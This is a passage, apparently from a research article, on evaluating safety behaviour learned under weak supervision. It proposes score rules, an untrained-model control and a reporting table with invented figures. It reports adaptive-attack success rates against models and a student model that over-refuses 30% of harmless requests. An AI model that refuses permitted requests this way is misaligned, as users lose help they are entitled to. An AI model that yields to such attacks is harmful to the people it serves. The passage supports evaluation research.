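Refusing to give someone a recipe and helping someone make a bomb are not equally bad, so a simple subtraction is hard to defend as a final score. An alternative is a pass-or-fail check, like the one Chen and colleagues applied to refusals. For general capability, they disqualified a method if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's.

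A rule that only requires the two intervals to overlap is lenient when the test is small. On 200 harmless requests, the share fulfilled could fall from 90% to 81% and the intervals would still overlap. A stricter rule would fix the largest acceptable drop in advance, say three percentage points, and require the interval for the difference to exclude any larger drop.

### An untrained strong model as a control for size

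A student can beat its supervisor because it learned something useful from the labels or because it is a larger model. The strong model's score before any training on the labels, $u$, separates the two:

$$s - w = (u - w) + (s - u)$$

Suppose that before training on weak labels, the student handles 74% of requests safely on the ordinary test, 64% in the left-out category, 21% in the low-resource language and 9% under attack. Training then adds 8, 2, 1 and 0 points, respectively. In the left-out category, the trained student beats its supervisor by six points, and all six count as recovered in the performance gap recovered (PGR) score, even though the student already led by four before training.

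This control is especially important when the attacker is weak, because Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets generally resisted weak attackers better. It works less well if the untrained model is a base model that doesn't reliably answer requests, since its safe-response rate may be high because it writes nonsense. One remedy is to fine-tune the control only on harmless conversations, so that it learns to answer without any safety labels. Harmless training can itself weaken earlier safety behaviour, so if the strong model already had safety training, experimenters should report results for the control both with and without this fine-tuning.

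### A reporting format

A report on weakly supervised safety behaviour should begin with each model's training data, the source and number of the requests, the judge and its measured errors for each model, the number of training runs, and the attacker and its access and budget. The scores can then go into two tables. The first gives the raw rates, using the invented figures from above and further invented rates for harmless requests.

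| Test | Supervisor | Untrained strong model | Student | Ceiling model | Harmless requests fulfilled by supervisor, student, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 74% | 82% | 90% | 92%, 94%, 95% |
| Left-out harm category | 60% | 64% | 66% | 80% | 90%, 70%, 95% |
| Low-resource language | 20% | 21% | 22% | 25% | 75%, 82%, 84% |
| Adaptive attack, 1,000 queries | 8% | 9% | 9% | 7% | 92%, 94%, 95% |

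The second table gives the comparisons with 95% intervals, again assuming 1,000 harmful requests per test and independent errors. It includes PGR only where the gap is at least ten points and at least four standard errors.

| Test | Gain over supervisor | Shortfall from ceiling | PGR | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 ± 4 points | 8 ± 3 points | 60% (45% to 74%) | 40% (30% to 50%) |
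| Left-out harm category | 6 ± 4 points | 14 ± 4 points | 30% (10% to 48%) | 15% (5% to 25%) |
| Low-resource language | 2 ± 4 points | 3 ± 4 points | Gap too small | 2.5% (−2% to 7%) |
| Adaptive attack, 1,000 queries | 1 ± 2 points | −2 ± 2 points | No positive gap | 1.1% (−2% to 4%) |

A sentence or two on each test should accompany the tables. On ordinary requests, the student recovered roughly half to three quarters of the gap without refusing more harmless requests. In the left-out category it recovered less and refused 30% of harmless requests, so its gain in safety is doubtful. In the low-resource language all the models were unsafe, and the test was too small to show whether weak labels made any difference. The attacker succeeded on 91% of requests to the student within 1,000 queries. It succeeded on half the requests within 160 queries, compared with 40 for the supervisor and 320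 for the ceiling model.
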